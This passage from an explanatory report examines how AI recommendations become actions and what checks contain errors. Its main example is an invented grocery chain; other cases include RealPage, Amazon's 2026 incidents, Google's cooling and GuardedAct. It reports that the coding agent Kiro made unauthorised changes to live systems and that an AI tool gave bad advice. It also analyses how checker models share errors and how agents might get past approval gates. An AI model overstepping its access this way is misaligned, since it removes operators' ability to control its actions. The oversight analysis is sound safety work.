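For a chain that wants one model to check another, the important number is how often both accept the same wrong price. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the two checkers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

both accept it = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

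Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad prices. If they were independent, 1% of bad prices would get past both. That share rises to 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26 and 4.2% at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Halving each checker's error rate to 5% would help more than lowering the correlation to 0.26. Even with the correlation still at 0.36, 2.0% of bad prices would get past both.

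Their measurements are consistent with this. Across 15 models, paired models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a different type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A checker's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it has a different maker.

### Algorithmic monoculture

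The losses described so far come from mistakes that spread. Economists and computer scientists also study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended.

The standard model comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

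If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the second name on the list, even if the algorithm has overrated that person. Its own ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a perfect list would give the firms the two best candidates.

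The theorem applies most directly to rival companies that buy the same software. The stores of one chain have one owner and usually don't compete for the same thing, so a chain can't conclude from it that every store should set its own prices. But a second opinion is still valuable whenever the chain chooses repeatedly from one list, such as a list of possible sites for new stores.

It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models. Firms hired the weakest people when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest model from each developer, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection, so accuracy outweighed diversity. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the applicants to interview,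 about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been poor fits for the job. Almost everyone would have got at least one if each firm had picked its quarter at random. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

### What a second vendor adds

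Two vendors are not independent if they use the same bad data. Any vendor's model would have produced a figure of about $2 from the grocery chain's mislabeled supplier file.

Shared instructions have a similar effect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would allow. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several vendors, writing in three programming languages. The researchers ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains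 them.

Variety still helped, however. When Ron and colleagues combined different programs in groups of three by voting, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the errors found in only one program but left many of the shared ones.

The grocery chain can calculate how much a second vendor would help. Suppose two vendors, each with an error rate of 0.2%, run 300 stores each. If their errors are independent, the break-even value of c rises from about 0.007 to 0.015. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to about 0.010. If the second vendor's error rate is 0.6%, the chain would do better giving all 600 stores to the first vendor, even if the two vendors' errors are independent. Chen's results fit this. Voting among models of unequal quality usually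 did worse than the best single model, but in one test a varied group of similarly good models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than repeated answers from the best one.

Insurers have also begun to distinguish using different vendors from having independent risks. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends that organisations using several agents check which agents share an underlying model, training data or instructions, especially when one agent evaluates another.

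A chain can also measure the overlap directly by running both vendors' systems on the same past decisions and counting how often both were wrong. Some of those decisions should include bad input, such as a mislabeled cost file, because a test on clean data would miss mistakes that come from the data. There is some evidence that such measurements are useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models that scored higher on a measure of diversity tended to produce fewer wrong majority votes, after allowing for how capable the models were. The correlation was modest, at about −0.21.

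## Where a recommendation becomes an action

A second vendor's disagreement can prevent a loss only if the chain learns of it before the wrong price reaches the tills. The chain therefore needs to know the point at which a recommendation becomes an action.

### What happens if nobody does anything?

The simplest way to tell a recommendation from an action is to ask what happens if nobody responds. Suppose the model in the invented grocery chain proposes its $2 price at six in the evening, after everyone who could object has gone home. If the tills charge $2 the next morning instead of $20, the model's output was an action rather than a recommendation.

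Whether a system recommends or executes is best judged one action at a time, because the answer can differ within one product. At Dollar Tree, for example, the answer is different for changing the temperature than for sending a technician.

A recommendation can also cross the boundary before it is executed. If managers have from six until midnight to object to the $2 price, it crosses at six, because from then on it will take effect at midnight unless somebody stops it. The delay is useful only if someone looks at the list before midnight.

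Doing nothing is not always safe. If the software proposes a milk order and nobody approves it, the store runs out of milk, which is one legitimate reason to let software place orders by itself. The test is also limited, because it identifies who would have to act but not whether that person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

### Four stages and five arrangements

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the grocery chain, the software gathers supplier costs and sales figures, analyses them to forecast demand, chooses a price and sends it to the tills. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, so the chain may need to assess how automated its pricing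 is at each stage separately.

A chain can fully automate the first two stages without changing any prices, as long as it has no rules that act on the results, like the rules Cloudflare's customers apply to its bot scores.

The paper also gives a ten-point scale for choosing and acting, which grew out of earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then carries it out. The two levels are almost the same for a reviewer who reads everything, but if the reviewer is too ill or busy to respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

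Most arrangements in chains resemble one of these five:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who carries it out | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person, after reading the suggestion | A person | Nothing changes |
| Approve each item | Software proposes, a person approves | Software | Nothing changes |
| Act unless vetoed | Software | Software, after a delay | The action happens when time runs out |
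| Auto-accept within limits | Software, inside the limits | Software | Small changes happen and larger ones usually wait |
| Act and report | Software | Software | The action happens and a person learns of it later |

To choose between them, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest looking first at the effects on the people who remain: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency (checking less because the system is usually right) and their loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it acts wrongly. By these criteria, a shop's temperature is a much better candidate for "act and report" than its prices, partly because a technician can still read a thermometer.

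A company may choose one arrangement and end up with another, without anybody deciding to change it.

### A default setting: RealPage and automatic rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that proposes rents for apartments. Landlords use it across many properties, so a setting that RealPage chooses can affect far more buildings than any one landlord manages. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, chiefly over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. The case was about competition rather than wrong prices, but the amended complaint in the Federal Register (2025) describes the software's auto-accept feature in unusual detail. The claims cited here from the complaint are allegations, because the case against RealPage was settled without a trial.

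Every morning, the software proposed a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in one property. The property manager could accept that rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. An auto-accept feature could accept the proposed rent automatically if the change was within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, or $60 and $160 on a rent of $2,000. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off.

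They could also choose partial auto-accept, in which the software reduced any increase above the limit to the limit and applied it without waiting for a person. If the limit was 4% and the software proposed an increase of 5%, the rent went up by 4%.

At the grocery chain, partial auto-accept with a limit of 8% a week would make the error gradual. The $20 product would cost $18.40 after one week and about $14.33 after four, and its price would keep falling toward $2. The chain would lose far less in the first hours and have much more time to find the bad supplier file, but no single price change would look strange to someone who saw only that day's changes.

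According to the complaint, RealPage instructed staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was "on", with limits in place, when setting up a new client. Training material described building clients' trust until they let it run with very wide limits, which was equated with accepting all recommendations. If a landlord did not want the feature, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, at which it accepts no changes. After that, someone could move the boundary between recommendation and execution by editing the limits, without a separate decision about whether to let software set rents.

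RealPage (2024) said that its customers decide their own rents, "always have 100% discretion" to accept or reject a recommendation and are never punished for declining one. The Justice Department's figures give this some support. From January 2017 to June 2023, landlords accepted only 40–50% of recommendations for new leases, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. As a sign of wider influence, the department's complaint also cites a figure of more than 85% for final prices within 5% of the recommendation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. A manager who ignored the recommendation and kept the previous day's rent would often have been within 5% anyway.

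None of these figures separates the landlords who used auto-accept from those who reviewed each rent. A separate lawsuit by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a significant number of landlords delegated their pricing by turning on automatic acceptance or similar settings.

The settlement lets RealPage keep offering auto-accept, but without ready-made limits. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), each user must set its own limits, including the largest increase or decrease in rent. RealPage must not impede users from rejecting a recommendation or offer them incentives to accept one. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it early. RealPage points out that it paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, and says it had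 been making most of these changes for over a year. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

Making users enter a number is a modest but sensible remedy, because somebody at each landlord now has to think about the limit at least once. But landlords can still choose the same numbers. The complaint describes how a director at Greystar, a large landlord, shared the company's standard auto-accept settings with a competitor that asked for them. A landlord can also enter a limit so wide that it accepts every recommendation.

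One RealPage product, AI Revenue Management, uses machine learning to predict how many people will apply for an apartment or renew a lease. The auto-accept feature, by contrast, is an ordinary rule that compares a proposed change with a limit, and it would work the same way on prices from a spreadsheet.

### Approval as a routine

The boundary between recommendation and action can also move while every setting stays the same. Suppose the grocery chain turns off auto-accept and asks a pricing manager to approve each change. With 2,000 changes to review in an hour, she has 1.8 seconds for each. The official answer to the test is still that nothing happens without her, but if she approves the whole list every evening, the chain has something close to auto-accept without the limits.

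RealPage's software shows how a product's design can encourage this. By the Justice Department's account, a property manager could accept many recommended rents at once but had to reject them one by one, with "specific business commentary" for each. The manager had to cite something the model couldn't take into account, such as construction work in the building, and not just a preference for a different price. A RealPage pricing adviser then read the explanation, and if the adviser disagreed, the matter went to the manager's superior.

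A manager with 20 floor plans could accept everything in one action, but rejecting everything required 20 written explanations and perhaps an awkward phone call. Managers were also expected to finish by 9:30 a.m., so it is slightly surprising that they changed or refused as many recommendations as they did.

Written reasons can reveal what a model is missing, and the settlement still allows landlords to record them. The problem is asking for them only when someone refuses a recommendation. An approval screen could also ask for a reason when someone accepts an unusually large change. A company can begin to check its review process by counting how many recommendations its reviewers refuse, since a year without refusals means either that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading the recommendations.

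### Amazon's week in March 2026

A person can act on an AI's advice using a tool with much greater reach than the AI has. Amazon says this happened in one of a series of failures in its online shop.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week, according to a Financial Times report described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026). Press reports based on internal documents give figures for two of them.

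On Monday, 2 March, Amazon customers around the world saw wrong delivery times when they put items in their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* reports that the incident caused roughly 1.6 million website errors and nearly 120,000 lost orders. It also reports that an internal review identified Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as one of the main contributors.

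On Thursday, 5 March, Amazon customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Ars Technica's *Amazon appears to be down, with over 20,000 reported problems* (2026) shows complaints on Downdetector, a website that collects user reports, starting to rise at 1:41 p.m. Eastern time and peaking at 20,804 less than two hours later. The failure lasted about six hours. In a statement carried by Rooprai, Amazon said the problem "was related to a software code deployment". NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, puts the loss at 6.3 million orders and reports that someone had changed the live system without using the formal documentation and approval process. The documents do not attribute this change to AI.

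In its own published account, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Amazon doesn't date the wiki incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, since the internal review connects that one to Q.

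The two sides disagree about how much AI contributed. The briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to the Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that the later one did not mention AI-assisted changes. Somebody may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and no public evidence shows which.

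Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of an AI tool giving an engineer bad advice. The briefing note's phrase "AI-assisted change" is also vague. It could mean code that an AI wrote or a change that an engineer made after asking a chatbot a question, so the note does not contradict Amazon's statement about AI-written code.

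They also disagree about new approval rules. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the shop's technology, wanted senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it has no such requirement. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review each change, engineers must document it and an automated system must check it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

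Amazon denies that it has new approval rules "for engineers working with AI tools". *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, describes a reset that covers critical changes in general, which is compatible with the denial. The report of a senior sign-off rule conflicts with the denial, unless Amazon considered the rule and dropped it.

### Did the source of the advice matter?

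The change with no reported link to AI led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the one with a link. What an engineer's change could reach, and what checks it had to pass, may have mattered more than where the idea came from. Amazon's complaint about its own systems is consistent with this. An engineer who read the outdated wiki page without any help from AI and made the same change would have caused the same damage.

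But two incidents are weak evidence, and they differed in other ways. On 2 March customers saw the wrong delivery date but could still order, while on 5 March many could not buy anything for hours. That difference alone could explain most of the gap. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the two changes reached the same number of customers.

The comparison also covers only half of the problem. Losses over a year depend on how many bad changes engineers make and how much is lost from each one. The reach of the tools mainly affects the loss from each change. The number of bad changes depends on the quality of the advice and the speed of the work, because engineers who use AI can make more changes in a day. According to NDTV's summary, the extra code has strained Amazon's usual reviews, and Treadwell traced the run of incidents back to the third quarter of 2025. If AI tools doubled the number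 of bad changes, Amazon's losses would double even if each change had the same reach as before.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* mainly blames the AI, arguing that language models predict text without understanding its consequences. This explanation doesn't fit the wiki incident well, because the page itself was out of date. A better argument against the AI tool is that it may have hidden the page's age. A wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and an engineer who sees a date from three years ago may hesitate. That date is missing when the tool repeats the advice in a new, confident paragraph. Whether this happened at Amazon is unknown, but it is easy to guard against by making the tool show its source and the date.

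OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December, after Kiro, an AI coding agent, made unauthorised changes to live systems. Amazon again blamed user error. Q's answer would have had no effect if the engineer had ignored it, but Kiro, by this account, made the changes itself. A person could only have prevented them by restricting its access beforehand or stopping it in time.

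A company whose staff use AI assistants should therefore apply the test twice, asking what happens if nobody acts on the AI's advice and what happens if an employee acts on it and nobody else intervenes. At Amazon, the second case resulted in wrong delivery times across its marketplaces. Limiting what one employee can change at once would reduce the damage from an error, whether it came from an old wiki page, a tired engineer or a mistaken AI model.

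### Google's cooling: from advice to control

Google deliberately changed the point at which its AI's recommendations became actions. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe AI models that learned from thousands of sensors how to reduce the large amounts of electricity Google's data centres use for cooling. At that stage the system only gave recommendations, so the pumps and chillers would have run as before if the operators had ignored them. In a test at a working data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40% while the recommendations were in use.

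The operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so by 2018 Google had let the AI control the cooling directly at several data centres (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and selects the one that saves the most energy within its safety limits. The data centre then applies the new settings unless someone intervenes.

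Google added several safeguards when it removed the operator's approval:

- The AI estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- The central system checks its chosen actions against limits that the operators wrote.
- The local control system at the data centre checks them again, against limits of its own.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules then take over.

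The local check is particularly valuable in a system that serves many sites, because each data centre can reject an instruction from the central system. Cloudflare's servers had no workable way to do that when the bad feature file arrived. However, a local limit that blocks dangerous temperatures will still allow a setting that is safe but wasteful.

Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings rose from about 12% when direct control began to about 30% roughly nine months later, as the system collected more data.

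The method has since moved into ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, where similar AI control cut energy use by 9% and 13%. Giving up human approval is less risky in cooling than in most systems because temperatures change slowly, sensors show within minutes whether an action worked, and the old rules can still take over.

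### Utah: a boundary that moves at the 101st patient

Mistakes are more serious in prescribing medicine, and Utah is loosening human control there on a fixed schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew clinicians' prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but Nolla Health's AI chooses the initial treatment.

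For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The biggest change comes at patient 101. Until then, no prescription goes out before a physician has reviewed the case. From patient 101 on, prescriptions go out without waiting for that review. A physician still reviews every case up to the 500th, so the pilot could truthfully describe both periods as "physician-reviewed", but in the later period the review can only correct a prescription that has already been issued.

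A hundred patients can be enough to show that a system is often wrong, but not that it is very safe. An AI that made a serious mistake with 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100. If it made no mistakes in 100 patients, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With no mistakes in 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake and that later patients resemble the early ones. That may be enough evidence to continue with skin treatments from a short list, but it would be much too little for a drug that can kill.

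Weekly sampling catches widespread faults quickly but can take months to catch rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If an update made the AI choose the wrong treatment for everyone, the next sample would show it, though a week's patients might already have their prescriptions. A fault that affected only 1% of patients, perhaps those with one uncommon allergy, would have an 18% chance of appearing in each week's sample. It would take about 12 weeks for the physician to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

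## Checks before an action is carried out

Checks that run before an action is carried out can stop an error from taking effect, whereas reviewing a weekly sample of decisions can catch a wrong prescription only after the patient has received it. The checks that take the least work need no reviewer. Software compares each proposed action with a fixed rule and blocks any action that breaks it.

### Would a fixed limit stop the $2 price?

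Suppose the mislabeled cost in the grocery chain's supplier file is $15. The pricing model then adds its usual third to $1.50 a pack instead of $15. The chain could run any of these checks, whose limits are as invented as the chain:

| Check | Does it stop the $2 price? |
|---|---|
| The cost must be a positive number | No, because $15 is one |
| The cost per pack may move at most 30% from the last file | Yes, it fell 90% |
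| The price must be above the recorded cost | No, the recorded cost is now $1.50 |
| The price must be above $12, a floor that a buyer entered by hand | Yes |
| The price may move at most 20% in a day | Yes |
| Price cuts may cost the chain at most $20,000 a day | Yes, after 22 minutes of sales, or in advance if the check uses a sales forecast |
| A store may order at most 100 packs | No, it ignores prices |
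| One change may reach at most 30 stores | No, but the loss falls from $54,000 an hour to $2,700 |

The rule against selling below cost fails here because it takes the cost from the same bad file the model uses, so a price of $2 looks profitable. A price floor helps in this case only if it is based on a different source.

Order caps have a similar weakness. The bad file would also make a store that needed 40 packs order four "cases" and receive four packs. A maximum order size wouldn't catch this, because the order is too small. If the supplier instead labeled a case as a single pack, the store would order 40 packs and receive 400. The cap of 100 would miss that as well, because the software would count only 40. A dollar cap would stop it, because 40 cases cost $6,000 and 40 packs cost $600.

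Unlike the others, the limit on stores does not check whether a price is good or bad, so it still works when every other number is wrong. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, chose a limit of this kind after its outage in October 2025. AWS reports that failing health checks caused connection errors that day on some of its load balancers, which spread requests across servers. It then announced a "velocity control mechanism" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025) that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, whether or not the checks are right.

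Checks on machine-generated files work best when they compare a file with the previous version. Cloudflare's fixed limit on features would have let through a file three times the usual length. A rule that held back any file 50% longer than the last one would have caught the bad file of November 2025. A search for duplicate names would also have caught it. Cloudflare now has a written rule that "Services MUST validate that upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing". AI reviewers check code against the company's rules, and anything they flag needs an extra manual review. Cloudflare says the rules would have kept the faulty code out of its network, but rules written after a failure would usually have prevented it.

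### Errors that pass every limit

A price of $17 instead of $20 would pass all eight checks if the supplier's file understated the cost by 15%. At 30 stores open 14 hours a day, that price would cost the chain $6,300 a day. If nobody noticed for five weeks, the chain would lose slightly more than it would from four hours of the $2 price at all 600 stores.

A change that should happen but doesn't is harder to catch. Suppose the supplier raises its price from $15 to $22, but the file with the new price doesn't arrive. The chain goes on selling the product for $20 and loses at least $2 on each pack, or $6,000 an hour across all its stores. Nothing triggers the checks, because the recorded cost and the selling price haven't changed. The chain would need a separate alarm for late files.

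Small errors can also add up. If a wrong exchange rate makes 3,000 imported products 4% too cheap, each price change is still within the daily limit. The $20,000 budget would catch this only if the chain applies it to all price cuts combined, not to each one separately.

Tighter limits would catch more of these errors but also block more good decisions. A genuine clearance price of $2 fails the same checks as the faulty one, so someone has to be able to approve exceptions.

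### Sorting actions by reach and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

The grocery chain could forbid prices below the hand-entered floor, allow changes of up to 5% in up to 30 stores, and leave everything else to a manager. The system should check for forbidden prices first, so that a price below the floor stays forbidden even if the change is within the allowed limits.

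*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a fully autonomous agent that only reads data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. Even with that approval step, the assistant's mistakes can move money.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

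- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to undo the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

At six in the morning, the $2 price meets all three conditions because the chain knows the old price was $20, can send that price to the tills, and hasn't opened its stores yet. Once the first customer has paid $2, the third condition no longer holds. The chain can still correct the price, but it can't get the money back. It is therefore safer for software to release a price change overnight than at noon.

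Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 AI agent tools into five classes. They put 333 in the lowest class, for actions that only read. Of the other 203, 115 were in the highest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. Sorting takes judgment, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with suggestions from an AI, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 higher.

How much an action affects depends on the details of the request as well as on the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) notes that deleting records in bulk is far riskier without a filter than with one. In the grocery chain, "change a price" could mean changing it in one store or in 600. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compared 15 agent systems, found that some, including LangChain's approval function and ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the general tool rather than to the exact command.

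Medium-risk actions often get a short period in which someone can cancel them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 30 seconds, for example. That may be long enough for someone watching an assistant draft an email, but not for a pricing manager with 2,000 changes to review.

Sorting actions more carefully doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. A simple rule that asked for approval before every write would have asked 1,895 times, and their own guard, which also checks for data leaving the system, would have asked 1,904 times. In the 29 attack runs they could analyse, the guard would have stopped the harmful action every time and the simple rule 18 times. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

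### GuardedAct: one score for both

Software can be required to get approval before every action, have its actions reviewed afterwards, or act until it detects a sign of risk. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as common patterns. The difficulty with the third is turning "a sign of risk" into a number.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests such checks in GuardedAct, a system that repairs applications made up of many small services. When something fails, a language model proposes a ranked list of repairs, drawn from only five types of action, such as restarting a service or restoring its earlier settings.

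GuardedAct tries each repair on a simulated copy of the application. It then estimates the blast radius, B, from the services that the repair slows down or breaks, how long this lasts and how much traffic they carry. It combines B with a measure of reversibility, r:

score = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The value of r depends only on the type of repair. It is 0.9 for restoring earlier settings, 0.45 for limiting the rate of requests, 0.3 for moving traffic elsewhere, 0.2 for gradually taking a service out of use and 0.1 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if the score is 0.6 or more, and otherwise sends it to a person.

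Cai and colleagues tested this on an imitation social network. They created five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and compared GuardedAct with three simpler methods:

| Method | Application recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | 0% |
| Fixed rule for each fault | 66% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | 0% |
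| Language model limited to the five types of repair | 78% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

More than half of the improvement over the unrestricted model came from limiting it to five types of repair, before any simulation or scoring. A short list of permitted actions is also much easier to build than a simulated copy of a company's systems.

The average recovery time of 61.4 seconds probably leaves out most of the time spent waiting for human review. Reviewers would have had to respond very quickly for the average to include the 35% of actions that needed review.

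Two other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94%, with only 5% of actions still going to a person. But removing the gate reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points from GuardedAct's normal level. Both can be true only if the last 5% of actions made a difference of more than 20 points, which seems unlikely unless each trial involved many actions. The direction of the harm result is more believable. As Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%.

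### Why the score needs a cap beside it

The formula has a weakness that matters more to a chain than to one application. For simplicity, let B be the number of stores that an action touches. Suppose the software proposes restarting the tills in 240 stores, and another proposal would touch all 600. The restart scores:

1 − (240 ÷ 600) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.64

The score is above 0.6, so the software restarts the tills in 240 stores without review. Without the larger proposal on the list, 240 would be the largest blast radius, the same restart would score 0.1, and a person would have to approve it.

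When the list includes a proposal for 600 stores, a restart can reach as many as 266 stores without approval. Since a language model writes the list, one absurd suggestion can make it easier for all the others to skip approval. The check can also be too strict. If the only proposal is to restart the tills in one store, it scores 0.1 and has to wait for a person to approve it.

Restoring earlier settings never scores below 0.9, whatever its reach, so GuardedAct would always do it automatically. This is reasonable if the earlier settings are good, but all 600 stores could receive faulty ones at once.

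GuardedAct also labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those from 50 past incidents, so the label doesn't depend on the other proposals. However, the published rule for acting automatically uses only the score. A chain using the formula should add an absolute cap, such as 30 stores, above which every action needs approval. The restart in 240 stores would then go to a person regardless of the other proposals.

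The cap would not help if the software chose the wrong target. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can automatically carry out a repair that looks safe in simulation but is applied to a healthy service instead of the faulty one.

### What a person should approve

When an action reaches a person for approval, the design of the approval step determines what that person is agreeing to. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a detailed design for AI agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The design is a proposal without measurements, but most of it would work just as well for prices.

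The gate holds the action and shows the reviewer its exact arguments, meaning the values the software will use, along with who requested the action and why. For a price change, the reviewer needs to see "$2, in 600 stores", because "Update the price of this product" is too vague.

A preview then shows what would change. For the grocery chain, it could show the price falling from $20 to $2 and revenue falling by $54,000 per hour at normal sales volume. The second figure is particularly useful because a manager who checks hundreds of prices may overlook a missing zero but will probably notice $54,000.

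The approval covers only that action. Podala Narasimha enforces this with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the exact contents of a request. If anything in the request changes, the code changes too. If a manager approves $18 in 40 stores and a later step changes this to $2 in 600 stores, the codes no longer match and the gate blocks the change.

The approval also expires. A manager who approves a price on Friday has judged it by Friday's costs. If a fault delays the change until the following Thursday, somebody should review the price again.

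Finally, the gate refuses any action that no rule allows. This is a good default because a forgotten rule then causes only a delay, whereas if the gate allowed everything by default, a forgotten rule could let an agent restart live systems without review. The sample code in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has such a gap. The design is meant to let agents restart software automatically in a development environment, where engineers try things out, but the code has a rule only for restarts in live systems, so it would refuse all the others.

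Podala Narasimha decides how much freedom to allow based on the type of action and where it happens, such as in staging or production. Staging is a realistic copy of the live system for final tests, and production is the live system.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
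| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

For a chain, the most useful part of this design is its outright ban on certain actions. Some actions are so rarely necessary that it makes more sense to forbid them than to ask a tired reviewer about them at night. For example, an agent can't shut down every copy of a live program, even with human approval. A second check at the entrance to the Kubernetes system enforces the same ban, so an agent that gets around the first check still can't shut them all down.

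The table doesn't account for how many sites an action affects. Restarting 600 programs needs one approval, the same as restarting one, because both are changes in production. Podala Narasimha partly makes up for this with budgets that limit how many changes an agent can make in a given period. A chain would also want the approval screen to show the number of stores affected, and perhaps a second approver above a certain number.

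Even careful checks can't make a bad judgment good. Podala Narasimha points out that an action can comply with every rule and still be unwise, and that people who receive too many requests tire of checking them.

### How many decisions can people review?

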